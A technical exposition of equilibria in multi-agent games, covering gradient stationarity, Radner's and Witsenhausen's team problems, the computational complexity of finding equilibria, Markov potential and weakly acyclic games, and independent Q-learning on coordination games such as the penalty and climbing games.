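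$$(\tilde\pi^i-\pi^i)\cdot\nabla_{\pi^i} J(\boldsymbol{\pi}) \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative policy } \tilde\pi^i$$

Every equilibrium satisfies this condition. In most optimisation problems the converse would fail, since a point can look optimal up close without being so. Here the converse holds too, provided that every state has a positive probability of occurring under every joint policy. The reason lies in the formula for the gradient:

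$$\frac{\partial J(\boldsymbol{\pi})}{\partial \pi^i(u^i \mid x)} = \frac{d(x)}{1-\beta}\;\bar Q^i(x,u^i)$$

The factor $d(x)$ is the discounted share of time that the system spends in state $x$. The term $\bar Q^i(x,u^i)$ is the long-run cost if agent $i$ takes action $u^i$ once and everyone then follows $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, averaged over the other agents' current actions. If no small change to agent $i$'s policy lowers its cost, the policy must already put all its probability in each state on actions with the lowest $\bar Q^i$. A policy with this property is optimal in a single-agent problem, so agent $i$'s policy is optimal in its induced decision problem and is therefore a best reply.

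The condition on states matters even for one agent. Suppose an agent starts in room A, where every step costs 1, and can either stay or move permanently to room B, where one action costs 2 per step and the other costs nothing. Its policy is to stay in A and, if it ever reaches B, to take the action that costs 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total discounted cost is 10. Moving to B without changing its policy there would raise the cost to 19, and changing only its policy for B would have no effect because the agent never gets there. No small change to the policy lowers the cost to first order, but making both changes fully would reduce it to 1.

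If every state occurs, stationarity guarantees a global optimum for a single agent but only an equilibrium for several agents, because each agent's stationarity condition takes the others' policies as fixed.

In the two-by-two game with $a=1$, the expected cost per round is $1+p+q-4pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 play action 2. The slopes are $1-4q$ in $p$ and $1-4p$ in $q$. Both are zero at $p=q=1/4$, so the game has a third equilibrium in which each agent plays action 2 a quarter of the time. To see the cost near this point, write $p=1/4+s$ and $q=1/4+t$:

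$$1+p+q-4pq \;=\; 1.25 - 4st$$

If only one agent moves, $s$ or $t$ is zero and the cost stays at 1.25. If both agents shift towards the same action, $st$ is positive and the cost falls, but if they shift in opposite directions, the cost rises. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle point. Its long-run cost is 12.5, which is higher than the costs of the two deterministic equilibria, 10 and −10.

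By contrast, both slopes are 1 at the worse deterministic equilibrium, $p=q=0$, so any small change raises the cost, even if the agents move together. If they raise $p$ and $q$ by equal amounts, the cost falls below its starting value of 1 only once both probabilities exceed one half.

*Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that this pattern is general. A strict equilibrium, in which any agent that deviates alone does strictly worse, is always deterministic. (An agent randomises at an equilibrium only between equally good actions, so it could switch to any one of them at no loss.) In a shared-cost game, the strict equilibria are exactly the strict local minima of the shared cost. An equilibrium in which every agent uses every action in every state with positive probability is a saddle point, unless all joint policies cost the same. After a small disturbance, agents that follow the gradient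 therefore drift away from such a mixed equilibrium but return to a strict one, whether or not it is optimal.

An equilibrium that is neither strict nor fully mixed can be at the maximum cost. In the machine example, the long-run cost is $9(1-pq)$, where $p$ and $q$ are now the probabilities of working. This cost is highest at $p=q=0$, but both slopes are zero there, so agents that follow the gradient from exactly this point never leave it. If both start with even a small probability of working, the slopes $-9q$ and $-9p$ are negative, so the agents move away.

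### When an equilibrium must be optimal

In some teams, every equilibrium is optimal. In 1962 Roy Radner studied "static" teams, in which each agent makes a private observation and no agent's action affects what another observes. The actions are real numbers, such as a force or a quantity to produce. Radner showed for a class of such teams that if the cost is continuously differentiable and strictly convex in the actions, a team-optimal policy exists and is the only person-by-person optimal policy, that is, the only equilibrium (recounted in Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, *On the Existence of Optimal Policies*, 2015).

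In the simplest case, the agents have no observations and each picks one number $u^i$. At an equilibrium, no agent can lower the cost by changing its own number, so every partial derivative of the cost is zero, and so is the gradient. If the cost is convex, a point with zero gradient is a global minimum. If it is strictly convex, that minimum is unique.

When agents have observations, each agent's policy is a function from its observations to its actions. If the team averages two joint policies, each agent's action for any given observations is the average of its actions under the two policies. Because the cost is convex, the cost of the averaged policy is at most the average of the two original costs. This step requires a static team, because the observations must be the same under both policies.

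Differentiability is also essential. Suppose two agents share the cost

$$|u^1-u^2| + 0.1\,\big[(u^1)^2+(u^2)^2\big]$$

which is strictly convex but has a kink wherever the two numbers are equal. The optimum is $u^1=u^2=0$, with a cost of 0. But $u^1=u^2=5$ is also an equilibrium, with a cost of 5. An agent that moves alone from 5 towards 0 loses at least as much by disagreeing with its partner as it gains from the smaller number.

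Radner's theorem applies, for example, when two agents want their actions to add up to an unknown quantity $x$ without being large, with cost $(u^1+u^2-x)^2+(u^1)^2+(u^2)^2$. The quantity $x$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agents see $y^1$ and $y^2$, each equal to $x$ plus an independent error with the same distribution as $x$. Suppose agent 2 plays $u^2=k\,y^2$ for some number $k$. Agent 1's best estimate of both $x$ and $y^2$ is $y^1/2$, so setting the derivative of its expected cost to zero gives $u^1=(1-k)\,y^1/4$. The two rules match if $k=(1-k)/4$, which gives $k=1/5$. The agents are therefore at an equilibrium when each plays a fifth of its own reading, and by Radner's theorem no other pair of rules, linear or not, has a lower expected cost.

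The theorem gives very little for games with finitely many actions. The agents can make their choices continuous by randomising, but the expected cost is then linear in each agent's own probabilities. In a two-by-two game, the second derivatives of the cost in $p$ and in $q$ are therefore zero, and only the mixed derivative $m$ remains. The cost has curvature $m$ in the direction where both probabilities rise together and $-m$ in the direction where one rises as the other falls, so one of these curvatures is negative unless $m$ is zero. The expected cost of a one-state game is thus convex only if the agents are not coupled, in which case they have nothing to coordinate. More generally, Yüksel (2016) observes that the convexity expected with a single, fully informed decision maker fails for a large class of stochastic teams.

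### Witsenhausen's example

In a dynamic team, one agent's action can affect what another agent sees. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control*, used a team of two to show that linear rules need not be optimal for dynamic teams, even if the system is linear, the noise Gaussian and the cost quadratic. This disproved a natural conjecture that followed from Radner's result.

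Nature draws a number $x$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller sees $x$ and moves it to $f(x)$. The second controller sees only $f(x)+v$, where $v$ is normal noise with variance 1, and has to guess $f(x)$. Its guess is $g(f(x)+v)$. The shared cost charges for the move and for the error of the guess:

$$J(f,g) = E\Big[k^2\big(x-f(x)\big)^2 + \big(f(x)-g(f(x)+v)\big)^2\Big]$$

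For $k=0.1$ and $\sigma=10$, Witsenhausen's formulas give two equally good linear solutions, each with a cost of 0.99. The first controller can either leave $x$ almost unchanged, so that the second has to guess a widely varying number from a noisy observation, or push $x$ almost to zero, which makes guessing easy but incurs a high control cost.

Each of these pairs is an equilibrium. If one controller uses a linear rule, the other faces a standard one-stage problem whose best solution is also linear, so neither can improve on the best linear pair by changing only its own rule. But the two controllers can do much better by changing their rules together. The first moves $x$ to $+10$ if it is positive and to $-10$ if it is negative. The second then only has to tell $10$ from $-10$, and it almost never gets this wrong when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The total cost is about 0.404,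 nearly all of it from the first controller's moves.

The first controller's action also serves as a message to the second. Neither controller gains from adopting this code alone, because the first must encode the message and the second must decode it. Radner's argument fails here because changing $f$ also changes what the second controller sees. If the team averages two joint policies, the second controller's guess is no longer the average of its guesses under the two original policies, and the cost is not convex in the policies.

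Witsenhausen proved that an optimal pair exists but did not find it. He noted that his own nonlinear pair was far from optimal, and his computer experiments pointed to a large, possibly infinite, number of stationary points. According to Gupta and colleagues, nobody had found an explicit form for the optimum by 2015. They also describe a condition, called a "partially nested" information structure, that restores linear solutions in problems of this type. It requires that whenever one agent's action affects what a second agent sees, the second agent also knows everything the first knew.

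In a shared-cost game every agent sees the whole state, so no agent has to communicate it through an action. The bad equilibria of the two-by-two game therefore arise only because each agent's objective depends on the other's policy.

### Computing an equilibrium and computing the optimum

For a small game with a known cost table, finding the optimum and finding an equilibrium are both trivial. Ghosh and Hollender (2024) point out in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* that one only has to pick the lowest-cost entry in the table, which is both the optimum and an equilibrium.

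The table itself becomes the problem when there are many agents, because its size grows exponentially with their number. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, therefore restrict their analysis to games with a compact description, as is usual in this field. A network coordination game is one example. Its agents are the nodes of a graph, and each connected pair has a small table of its own. With 100 agents and two actions each, the pair tables contain at most 19,800 numbers, while the full table would have about $10^{30}$ entries. (An agent in such a game usually incurs only the costs of its own pairs. Giving every agent the total cost instead leaves the equilibria unchanged, because an agent's action does not affect the pairs to which it does not belong.)

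Finding the optimum of such a game is NP-hard. If an algorithm could do it in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the game's description, then every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also have a polynomial-time algorithm. Suppose each agent has two actions, and each connected pair costs 1 if its agents choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The best joint action then splits the graph into two groups with as many connections between them as possible, which is the NP-hard maximum cut problem. Private information can also make the optimum hard to find. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* credits Tsitsiklis and Athans with the proof that the general static team problem is NP-hard. In *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (1985), they suggested that "optimality may be an elusive goal".

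An equilibrium is easier to find in the cut game. Agents take turns, and an agent switches if more than half of its neighbours have chosen the same action as it has. Each switch lowers the total cost by at least 1, so with 100 agents the process ends after at most 4,950 switches. In the resulting equilibrium at least half of the connected pairs differ, which limits how bad it can be. But if the pairs have very different costs that take many digits to write, each switch may lower the total cost only slightly, and the process can take exponentially many steps. Computer scientists call the class of such step-by-step searches for a local optimum PLS. Finding a deterministic equilibrium of a network coordination game is "complete" for PLS, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class.

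A randomised equilibrium would also suffice, and it might be easier to find. Finding one is a problem in a second class, PPAD, which covers finding fixed points of continuous functions and equilibria of games in general. Problems in both PLS and PPAD form the class CLS, for "continuous local search". The typical CLS problem is to find a point where gradient descent on a smooth function stops. In a one-state shared-cost game, every such point is an equilibrium, because equilibria and first-order stationary policies coincide. Researchers use these classes instead of NP-hardness because an equilibrium always exists and is easy to check. Ghosh and Hollender explain that a problem with these two properties cannot be NP-hard unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers believe is false.

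Three results show that some shared-payoff games are as hard as anything in CLS. The first is in *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020), which considers games whose common payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on five players. The proof turns a gradient descent problem into a game whose players jointly write down a number in binary, one bit each. To get from 0111 to 1000, all four players have to switch at once, and none of them wants to switch alone, so they could get stuck where gradient descent would move on. Babichenko and Rubinstein solve this by adding a "veto player", who can override the last bits and so make the move with a single switch.

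Ghosh and Hollender show that two players are enough if both have to use the same randomised strategy, as two copies of one program would. This restriction rules out the easy solution of picking the best entry in the table. For instance, if the cost is 0 when the actions differ and 1 when they match, the optimal cost is 0, but two agents with identical strategies can do no better than each toss a fair coin, which gives an average cost of 0.5.

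The third result needs neither five-player terms nor symmetry. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, prove that finding an exact equilibrium of a network coordination game is CLS-complete even with two actions per agent. The total payoff in such a game is a sum of expressions like $1+p+q-4pq$, one for each connected pair, and contains no squared probabilities. Earlier hardness proofs for quadratic functions relied on squares, so the new proof replaces each square with a product of two copies of the same variable. The difficulty is ensuring that every equilibrium of the resulting game still yields a solution to the original problem. Either the two copies agree and their common value gives the solution, or a group of control players settles on a deterministic local optimum that encodes one.

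### What this means for learners

One computer could simulate all the agents, so a learning rule is also an algorithm. If independent learners could reach an exact equilibrium of every network coordination game in polynomially many steps, this simulation would solve every problem in CLS in polynomial time. Most researchers think this is impossible, although nobody has proved it. The same hardness applies to shared-cost games with many states, because a one-state game is a special case of them.

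However, these results concern exact equilibria, or approximations with exponentially small errors. In an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, no agent can lower its cost by more than $\epsilon$ by changing only its own policy. Babichenko and Rubinstein note that gradient descent finds approximate rest points in a number of steps polynomial in $1/\epsilon$. If the number of steps grows like $1/\epsilon^2$, as in the bound that *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves for exact gradients, ten more binary digits of precision require about a million times as many steps. This growth is not a concern if an error of one per cent is acceptable. Researchers also constructed the hard games as worst cases for their proofs, and typical games may be much easier.

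The results also do not explain why learners get stuck at a bad equilibrium in a small game such as the two-by-two one, which poses no computational problem. With $a=1$, its learners get stuck because action 2 is better for one agent only if the other plays it more than a quarter of the time. An agent that has settled on action 1 and tries action 2 in 5 per cent of rounds plays it far too rarely for that.

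## Games with different costs that still behave like a shared-cost game

When the agents in a shared-cost game take turns switching to best replies, the process has to stop, because every switch lowers the cost they all share. The same argument works for agents with different costs if a single function of the joint policy falls whenever an agent lowers its own cost. Many games with different costs have such a function.

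### Two drivers and two roads

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games in 1996, for one-shot games in which each agent picks one action and the game ends. An exact potential function $\phi$ gives each joint action a number such that

$$\phi(v^i,\mathbf{u}^{-i})-\phi(u^i,\mathbf{u}^{-i}) = c^i(v^i,\mathbf{u}^{-i})-c^i(u^i,\mathbf{u}^{-i})$$

for every agent $i$, any two of its actions $u^i$ and $v^i$, and all actions of the others. If one agent switches alone, $\phi$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's own cost.

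Suppose two drivers each choose between two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes if one driver uses it and 18 minutes if both do. Road B always takes 20 minutes. Each cell gives driver 1's time, then driver 2's.

| | Driver 2 takes A | Driver 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 takes A | 18, 18 | 10, 20 |
| Driver 1 takes B | 20, 10 | 20, 20 |

The potential of a cell is the sum of the drivers' travel times if they join their roads one at a time and each driver's time is fixed on joining. If both take A, the potential is 10 + 18 = 28. If they split up, it is 10 + 20 = 30, and if both take B, it is 20 + 20 = 40.

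| Potential | Driver 2 takes A | Driver 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 takes A | 28 | 30 |
| Driver 1 takes B | 30 | 40 |

If driver 1 moves from A to B while driver 2 is on A, its time rises from 18 to 20 and the potential from 28 to 30. If driver 2 is on B, the same move raises driver 1's time from 10 to 20 and the potential from 30 to 40. The method works for any number of drivers and roads because the order of adding drivers does not affect the sum. We can therefore always add the switching driver last, which makes its term equal to its own travel time. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) also use this formula in *Markov α-Potential Games* and note that congestion games and one-shot potential games are equivalent.

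The potential is lowest when both drivers take A, so this is an equilibrium. Their times then add up to 36 minutes, compared with 30 if they take different routes. Minimising a potential therefore need not minimise total cost.

Driver 1's time minus the potential is −10 whenever driver 2 takes A and −20 whenever driver 2 takes B, whatever driver 1 does. In any potential game, an agent's cost is the potential plus a "dummy term" that depends only on the others. The agent can't change its dummy term, so its best replies are the same as in a shared-cost game where every agent's cost is $\phi$.

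A two-by-two game has a potential exactly when the coupling between the agents is the same calculated from either agent's costs. An agent's coupling is the sum of its costs in the two cells where the actions match, minus the sum in the two cells where they differ. For the two drivers, using each driver's own times, it is 18 + 20 − 10 − 20 = 8 for both, so a potential exists. If the two numbers differ, the agents could take turns switching actions through all four cells and back to the start, and the changes in the movers' costs would not add up to zero. The changes in a potential around such a loop must add up to zero, so no potential exists. In the game where agent 1 incurs a cost of 1 for matching and agent 2 a cost of 1 for differing, for example, the numbers are 2 and −2.

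### Potentials for games with states

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend the idea to games with states by replacing actions with policies and stage costs with long-run costs. A game is a Markov potential game if there is a function $\Phi$ such that

$$\Phi_x(\tilde\pi^i,\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i})-\Phi_x(\pi^i,\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}) = J^i_x(\tilde\pi^i,\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i})-J^i_x(\pi^i,\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i})$$

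for every agent, every starting state and all policies. A shared-cost game satisfies this with $\Phi_x=J_x$, because all the $J^i_x$ are the same function.

The argument about taking turns carries over with $\Phi$ in place of the shared cost, so every Markov potential game has a deterministic equilibrium.

### A potential in every state is not enough

A game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if the stage costs in every state have a potential. Leonardos and colleagues show this with a two-state game, stated in payoffs. In state 0, agent A receives 2 and agent B receives 0 at every step. In state 1, A receives 0 and B receives 2. Each agent chooses action 0 or 1, and the choices affect only the transition between states. The state stays the same if the two actions match and changes if they differ.

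Payoffs are constant within each state, so any constant is a potential for that state. In the game as a whole, however, the agents' interests are completely opposed. In state 0, A wants to stay, so it tries to match B's action, while B wants to leave, so it tries to choose a different action from A's. Whatever deterministic action A uses, B can choose the other one. The game therefore has no deterministic equilibrium and cannot be a Markov potential game.

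Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and both agents play action 0 in state 1, so they never leave it. Starting from state 0, matching gives A a total discounted payoff of 20 and B nothing. Differing gives A 2 in the first step and B a discounted total of 18 from the later steps. The coupling is 20 + 20 − 2 − 2 = 36 for A and 0 + 0 − 18 − 18 = −36 for B. These are unequal, so no potential exists.

The dummy terms cause the failure. In a one-shot game, an agent can ignore its dummy term because its actions don't affect that term. Here A's payoff of 2 in state 0 is entirely a dummy term, but A can try to collect it more often by influencing the next state.

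This can happen even if the agents largely agree. In another of Leonardos and colleagues' examples, two agents want to coordinate but prefer to coordinate on different actions. They keep playing as long as both choose action 0, and otherwise move permanently to a second state. Each agent's policy therefore affects how long play lasts, which affects how much of its own dummy term the agent collects. As a result, the game has no exact potential.

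The simplest repair is to assume that the agents' actions do not affect the transitions, so that $P(x'\mid x,\mathbf{u})=P(x'\mid x)$. The long-run cost is then

$$J^i_x(\boldsymbol{\pi})=\sum_{t\ge0}\beta^t\sum_{y}P(x_t=y\mid x_0=x)\;c^i(y,\boldsymbol{\pi}(y))$$

where $c^i(y,\boldsymbol{\pi}(y))$ is the expected stage cost in state $y$. No policy appears in the weights. If $\phi_y$ is a potential for state $y$, putting $\phi_y$ in place of $c^i$ gives a potential for the whole game. Alternatively, actions may affect the transitions if no agent's policy can change the discounted sum of its own dummy terms. Shared-cost games meet this second condition because their dummy terms are zero.

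The first assumption rules out most control problems because the agents can control only their immediate costs. A weaker assumption is that each agent has a local state that only its own actions affect. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) uses this assumption. It requires the change in the stage potential to match the change in an agent's payoff when the agent's local state changes as well as its action. Each agent must also act only on local information, because otherwise the others would react to changes in its state. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026), which models traffic, derives further conditions on stage payoffs and transitions. These are easier to check than conditions on long-run payoffs, which depend on both stage payoffs and transitions in a complicated way.

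*Coordinating Distributed Energy Resources with Nodal Pricing in Distribution Networks* (Brock, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies conditions of this kind to an electricity market. Households run batteries, electric cars and heat pumps, and the price at each location depends on their own and other households' consumption. But each household's decisions affect the future states of its own devices only, and the household sees only those devices, its own demand and the public wholesale price. Brock and colleagues prove that the market is a Markov potential game, so finding an equilibrium reduces to a single-agent decision problem. The equilibrium they computed on a standard test network was close to the social optimum.

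### Conflict that cancels out

A Markov potential game can contain a state where the agents' interests are directly opposed. In Leonardos and colleagues' example, two agents play a constant-sum game, and at the next step each receives the other's payoff from that game, divided by the discount factor. Suppose the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, with a discount factor of 0.9. One step later the winner gets about −1.11 and the loser about 1.11, which discount to −1 and 1. Each agent's discounted total over the two steps is therefore 0, whoever wins.

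The agents then move to a state with an ordinary potential game and return to the constant-sum game with a probability they cannot influence. The whole game has a potential, although its first state does not. A potential in every state is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the whole game to have one.

### Weakly acyclic and common-interest games

Agents that keep switching to better policies may still reach an equilibrium in a game without a potential. Arslan and Yüksel call a best reply "strict" if it lowers the agent's cost from at least one starting state. A strict best reply path is a sequence of deterministic joint policies in which one agent at a time switches to a strict best reply. A game is weakly acyclic if at least one such path leads from each deterministic joint policy to a deterministic equilibrium.

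Every Markov potential game is weakly acyclic. Each switch to a strict best reply lowers the potential, so these switches can't form a cycle. Other weakly acyclic games may contain cycles, but from every joint policy, some sequence of these switches leads to an equilibrium. Agents that choose at random among their strict best replies will eventually follow such a sequence to an equilibrium, and a learning rule can use this.

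In a common-interest game, some deterministic joint policy is best for every agent from every starting state, and any joint policy that isn't gives every agent a strictly higher total cost, summed over the starting states. Suppose agent 1's costs in the two-by-two coordination game are 1, 2 and −1 as before, but agent 2's are 3 if both play action 1, 4 if they differ and −3 if both play action 2. Both agents' costs are still lowest when both play action 2. The coupling is −4 for agent 1 and −8 for agent 2, so the game has no exact potential. It does have a weighted potential, because doubling agent 1's costs would make the couplings equal without changing any best reply.

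Agreement on the best outcome does not guarantee that best replies lead there. Yongacoglu and colleagues give this example in costs:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 | Agent 2 plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 10, 3 | 5, 7 | 20, 20 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 5, 7 | 10, 3 | 20, 20 |
| Agent 1 plays 3 | 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 0, 0 |

Both agents do best when they play action 3 together. But if both start with action 1, agent 1 switches to action 2, which cuts its cost from 10 to 5. Agent 2 then switches to action 2, agent 1 returns to action 1, and agent 2 does the same, which completes a cycle. At each step only one agent can lower its cost by switching, and it has only one best reply, so the agents never reach action 3.

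Changing one cost lets the agents leave the cycle. If agent 2's cost is 3 instead of 20 when agent 1 plays action 1 and agent 2 plays action 3, agent 2 has two equally good replies to action 1. If it picks action 3, agent 1 then switches to action 3 too, and both costs fall to 0. The game is now weakly acyclic, but it still has no potential because the cycle remains.

| Game | Shared cost | Exact potential | Weakly acyclic | Common interest |
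|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two-by-two game | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two drivers | no | yes | yes | no |
| Two-by-two game with different costs | no | no | yes | yes |
| Three-by-three game | no | no | no | yes |
| Three-by-three game with an exit | no | no | yes | yes |
| Leonardos and colleagues' two-state game | no | no | no | no |

Shared-cost games thus belong to all the other classes, and Markov potential games are a special case of weakly acyclic games. Common-interest games overlap with both Markov potential games and weakly acyclic games, without containing or being contained in either class.

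Checking whether a given game is weakly acyclic can be hard, and Guo and colleagues describe it as an open problem. One could draw a graph of all the strict best replies, but for two agents with two actions in each of ten states, the graph would already have to cover about a million deterministic joint policies. They also point out that few real-world games are provably Markov potential games.

### Measuring the distance from a potential game

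Guo and colleagues therefore ask how far a game is from having a potential. For any candidate function $\Psi$, they compare its change with the agent's own change in cost whenever one agent switches policy, and record the largest mismatch. The number $\alpha$ is the smallest value that any candidate can achieve:

$$\alpha=\min_{\Psi}\;\max_{x,\,i,\,\pi^i,\,\tilde\pi^i,\,\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i}}\Big|\big[\Psi_x(\tilde\pi^i,\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i})-\Psi_x(\pi^i,\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i})\big]-\big[J^i_x(\tilde\pi^i,\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i})-J^i_x(\pi^i,\boldsymbol{\pi}^{-i})\big]\Big|$$

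The candidates are continuous functions within fixed bounds, and Guo and colleagues prove that one of them achieves the minimum. A Markov potential game has $\alpha=0$, and every other finite game has a positive, finite $\alpha$. It is finite because $\Psi=0$ is always a candidate, and with $\Psi=0$ the mismatch is the agent's own change in cost. That change is at most $C/(1-\beta)$ if each agent's stage costs span a range of at most $C$.

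If a joint policy minimises the best $\Psi$, no agent can lower its cost by more than $\alpha$ by switching alone. This bound is useful only if $\alpha$ is well below the amount by which a switch can change an agent's cost. In the two-by-two game with different costs, played once, the couplings differ by 4. The best $\Psi$ spreads this difference evenly over the four possible switches, so $\alpha=1$, while a single switch can change an agent's cost by as much as 7.

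The two-state game of A and B is at the other extreme. Its four combinations of actions in state 0 form a cycle in which every switch can raise the mover's payoff by 18. Any potential must return to its starting value after a full cycle, so it fails to rise on at least one switch, and the mismatch there is at least 18. No switch in the game changes a payoff by more than 18, so $\alpha$ is exactly 18 and no potential fits better than the zero function.

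For larger games, Guo and colleagues derive upper bounds. Suppose each agent's stage cost is a shared cost plus a private part of at most $\kappa$ in size. Their bound is $\alpha\le 2\kappa/(1-\beta)^2$. A shorter argument gives a better one. Take the long-run shared cost as the potential. An agent's own long-run cost differs from it by at most $\kappa/(1-\beta)$ both before and after a switch, so

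$$\alpha\le\frac{2\kappa}{1-\beta}$$

With $\kappa=0.1$ and $\beta=0.9$, this bound is 2 and the published one is 20. If an agent's stage costs span a range of 1, its long-run cost can change by at most 10, so only the bound of 2 is informative. By this measure, a game is close to a shared-cost game if the private parts are small relative to the range of stage costs, however patient the agents are.

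Guo and colleagues also bound $\alpha$ for congestion games in which road use affects the next state. The bound falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of agents, because a single driver barely changes the traffic. But the model also divides each agent's payoff by $N$, so the payoffs shrink just as fast. Relative to the payoffs, the bound is small only if road use has little effect on the transition probabilities.

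A designer who knows the whole model can estimate $\alpha$ numerically. Guo and colleagues restrict the candidates to functions that are the long-run cost of some stage cost, with one unknown number for each state and joint action. Finding the best candidate means solving a linear program with infinitely many constraints, one for each possible switch of policy from each starting state. Its exact solution is an upper bound on $\alpha$. They tested this on a three-player game in which the players vote on a project that benefits everyone but also have private preferences. The estimate grew much more slowly with the discount factor than the value given by their formula. But the number of unknowns grows exponentially with the number of agents, and an independent learner has none of the information the program needs.

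Even with a small $\alpha$, a small policy change that lowers an agent's cost may raise the potential. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, this can happen when the change lowers the agent's cost by 0.01. *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry, 2024) therefore requires the mismatch between the changes in cost and potential to be at most a constant times the size of the policy change. This also limits the gap between the gradient of an agent's long-run payoff and that of the potential, which matters for agents that learn in small steps.

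## Independent Q-learning and the ways it fails to coordinate

The simplest rule for an independent learner is ordinary Q-learning over its own actions. Claus and Boutilier studied what happens when several agents use this rule at once in a repeated game with a single state. Because the state never changes, their version of the update leaves out future payoffs and moves the Q-value towards the latest payoff $r$ alone:

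$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a)\,]$$

The games and update rules that follow are in payoffs, as their authors published them, so higher numbers are better.

### Two equally good equilibria

In Claus and Boutilier's first game, two agents choose between two actions. Both receive 10 if their actions match and 0 if they differ. If the agents always choose at random, each action earns 10 half the time and every Q-value converges to 5. Neither agent then has a reason to prefer either action, and small chance differences may lead them to choose different ones.

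The agents do coordinate if they favour the action with the higher estimated value while they are still learning. Claus and Boutilier used softmax exploration, in which an agent picks action $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\tau}$. The temperature $\tau$ starts high, so choices are nearly random at first, and then falls. Suppose agent 2 happens to play action 1 in 60 per cent of the early rounds. Action 1 then gives agent 1 an average reward of 6, and action 2 an average of 4. Agent 1 therefore shifts towards action 1, which raises the average reward of action 1 for agent 2 as well. Over 100 trials the learners coordinated quickly, and they reached each of the two equilibria about half the time.

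Joint-action learners did only slightly better. They learn that matching has a payoff of 10, but in the example, weighting the joint values by the partner's past choices gives 0.6 × 10 = 6 for action 1 and 4 for action 2. An independent learner gets the same numbers by averaging its payoffs. Claus and Boutilier attribute the slight advantage to somewhat larger gaps between the joint-action learner's values, which make softmax favour the better action slightly more.

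### The penalty game

Their second game has three actions and a penalty $k$, which is zero or negative:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| Agent 1 plays b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays c | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

The joint actions (a, a) and (c, c) are optimal. A third equilibrium, (b, b), gives a reward of only 2, but an agent that plays b never incurs the penalty $k$. Against a partner that chooses at random, the expected reward is $(10+k)/3$ for a or c and 2/3 for b. Action b therefore looks best when $k$ is below −8. With $k=-100$, a and c each appear to be worth −30.

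Agents that initially explore at random are thus drawn to b, and once both play it, b is the best reply. Claus and Boutilier found that the agents became less likely to reach an optimal equilibrium as the penalty grew. They plotted this for joint-action learners and reported the same pattern for independent ones.

A joint-action learner at (b, b) at least has a record that a payoff of 10 is available. Claus and Boutilier tried to exploit this by valuing each action at the best payoff it could bring. This worked badly on its own, because a and c both had a best payoff of 10 and the agents could not coordinate on one. When the agents also weighted that best payoff by the estimated probability that the partner would play the matching action, they reached an optimal equilibrium every time. Claus and Boutilier saw little hope of a similar remedy for independent learners, but other researchers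 later found several.

### The climbing game

The climbing game, also from the 1998 paper, remains a standard test. *QSIM* (2026) uses a rearranged version to check whether a new method can escape a poor equilibrium.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The optimum is (a, a), and (b, b) is a worse equilibrium. Against a random partner, agent 1's three actions are worth

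$$\tfrac{11-30+0}{3}=-6.33,\qquad \tfrac{-30+7+6}{3}=-5.67,\qquad \tfrac{0+0+5}{3}=1.67$$

so the action that belongs to the optimum looks worst. Agent 2's values are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents therefore begin by favouring c, although (c, c) is not an equilibrium. Agent 1 would prefer a to c only if agent 2 played a at least 61 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly.

In a run of 2,500 rounds, Claus and Boutilier's learners first settled on (c, c). One agent then learned that b yields 6 against c, and switched. The other learned that b then yielded 7 instead of 6, and switched too. From then on they stayed at (b, b).

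Even this climb happens only if the agents explore very little. Suppose agent 2 normally plays c but tries a and b each a fraction $x$ of the time. For agent 1, b is then worth $6-35x$ and c is worth $5-10x$, so b is better only if $x$ is below 4 per cent. Once agent 1 has switched to b, agent 2 does the same only if agent 1 tries each of its other actions less than 2.7 per cent of the time. If the agents pick a random action with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ (ε-greedy exploration), they stay at (c, c) when $\varepsilon$ is above 12 per cent, stop at (b, c) when it is between 8 and 12 per cent, and reach (b, b) only when it is below 8 per cent.

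Claus and Boutilier conclude that, for both kinds of learner, the probability that the agents are playing an equilibrium approaches one if the step sizes shrink suitably, every action keeps a positive probability and is tried infinitely often, and the probability of exploring falls to zero. Their argument is informal, and the theorem doesn't say which equilibrium the agents reach. They doubt its practical value for complicated games, because each move toward an equilibrium takes longer as exploration becomes rarer, and the shrinking step sizes give new evidence less weight.

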